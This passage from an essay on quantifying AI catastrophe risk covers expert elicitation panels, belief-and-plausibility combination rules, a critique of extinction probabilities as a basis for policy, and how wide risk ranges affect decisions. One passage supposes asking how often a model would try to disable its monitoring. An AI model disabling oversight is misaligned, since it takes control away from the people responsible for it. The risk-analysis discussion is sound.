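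This kind of elicitation is expensive even for a narrow question. A trial of the method on how fires damage electrical cables involved eleven experts and integrators, three reviewers, three workshops and two other meetings. The NRC advises its staff to collect data instead whenever they can, and not to choose elicitation just to save money.

### Bringing the method to AI

The ransomware study by Murray and colleagues applied a similar approach to AI, giving a range for each step of an attack. The approach suits kinds of misuse that already happen, because records of past attacks can supply some of the numbers and test the others. Carlsmith's six steps have a similar structure, but there are no such records for the later ones.

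A panel on loss of control could still apply the rule about measurable quantities. It might ask in how many of 1,000 trials a particular model would try to disable its monitoring, or how many hours a company would need to shut down a system with ten million users. Researchers could check some of the answers, but they would have to judge how such results bear on the risk of a catastrophe.

Impartial members would also be hard to find, since many of the best-informed specialists work for AI companies. The time a panel takes may be the biggest obstacle. The first reports from the joint nuclear panels appeared about four years after the project began. The length of tasks that AI can complete now grows about tenfold a year, so even a one-year study could describe systems that companies had already replaced. Smaller panels that meet every few months would suit AI better, but they would involve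 less preparation and review.

### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts not only how probable a catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a die. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are hidden. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, based on the faces you have seen. The "belief" in a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. Its "plausibility" is 4/6, because all three hidden faces could also have stars. The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, which measures how much you don't know about the die.

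Lohn then combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's answer is evidence against catastrophe, multiplying their answers gives:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined belief in catastrophe is 3% and the plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so both figures become 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. If the experts meant the other 85% and 80% as "don't know" rather than "no catastrophe", there is no conflict. The belief is then 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, and the plausibility is 100%.

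The same two estimates can therefore produce very different answers depending on which rule the analyst chooses, which is a good reason to ask experts what they mean. Both rules assume that each expert has separate evidence, which is why 15% and 20% can combine to only 4.2%. AI specialists who have read the same papers don't meet that condition, so Lohn recommends a different method for them that works more like an average.

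The extra questions could also show where people disagree. In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the sceptics' probability was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. Lohn notes that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against it and the concerned group thought almost nothing was known. Lohn doubts this was the case, based on the reasons the groups gave, but nobody had asked them directly.

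Lohn concedes that people have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, and may be less accurate with them. Even with both figures, someone choosing between two policies still has to decide how much weight to give the possibilities between 3% and 32%.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not use estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers can count past accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. Astronomers can calculate the danger from large asteroids using physics and records of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI development and politics. That leaves personal judgment,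 which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". AI experts and superforecasters give very different estimates and seldom support them with a quantitative model.

A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, in their view. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better under a standard scoring rule.

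That number depends heavily on the set-up. Someone might give a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If the 1% estimates were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. A test made up of very unlikely events could therefore expose the error fairly quickly. It is harder to find 300 events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for the test to be relevant.

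Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI may be more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and some scoring rules discourage forecasts of zero by imposing an infinite penalty if the event happens. The penalty can't have deterred everyone, since seven people in the 2022 tournament answered zero.

Their main argument is about political legitimacy. A government that imposes burdensome restrictions, for example on the open release of AI models, should be able to justify them to the people affected. They think a guess is not enough. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk.

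A reader commenting on the essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restrictions are unnecessary and would increase the risk. The reader adds that a policy should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, so they leave possible underestimates out of their discussion. This is a reasonable principle for deciding who has to justify a law, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. An estimate of one in a million needs a reliable argument as much as an estimate of 25% does. Ord and colleagues' formula shows that doubt about the argument behind a tiny estimate usually raises the estimate, while doubt about a high estimate can easily lower it. The objection is a strong reason not to treat any one figure as authoritative,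 but a much weaker reason to assume that the danger is negligible.

### When does a wider range change the decision?

A panel can easily avoid overconfidence by widening every range. If it puts the risk of AI catastrophe between 0.01% and 99%, it is very hard to prove wrong, but it gives a government almost no guidance. A wide range may still honestly reflect what the panel knows, and whether the width matters depends on the decision the government faces.

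Suppose an accident at a plant would cost $10 billion and the panel's central estimate of its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year. The table shows what happens if the panel keeps that estimate but widens its range, assuming the usual lognormal curve.

| Error factor | 90% range, per year | Mean, per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 80,000 | $125,000 |
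| 30 | 1 in 3 million to 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 11,800 | $850,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5 million to 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,900 | $1.7 million |

A safeguard that would certainly prevent the accident and costs $50,000 a year is worth buying in every row, so more work on the range would not change that decision. One that costs $1 million a year is worth buying only if the mean is above 1 in 10,000. Widening the error factor from 3 to 30 brings that threshold inside the range. Someone who goes by expected loss would still make the same decision at 30, but a different one at 50.

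The last result is fragile because about three quarters of the expected loss in the bottom row comes from accident rates above the top of the 90% range. The experts gave those rates only a 5% chance, and the lognormal curve, not the experts, determines how high they go. When a decision depends on that part of the curve, the owner may do better to look for a cheaper safeguard or more data than to argue about the exact width of the range.

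The same reasoning applies to the 0.1% and 25% estimates of AI catastrophe. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government thinks it worth the cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least half a percentage point. The risk then has to be at least 5% to justify the measure, so the concerned group would adopt it and the sceptics would not. A government that averaged the two estimates would adopt it if it gave the concerned group more than about a fifth of the weight. Both groups would support a much cheaper measure if a reduction of a thousandth of a percentage point were enough to justify it.

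Both examples assume that the measure reduces the risk. If it would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, neither estimate would be a reason to adopt it. The government would then learn more from studying the measure's effects than from narrowing the range.
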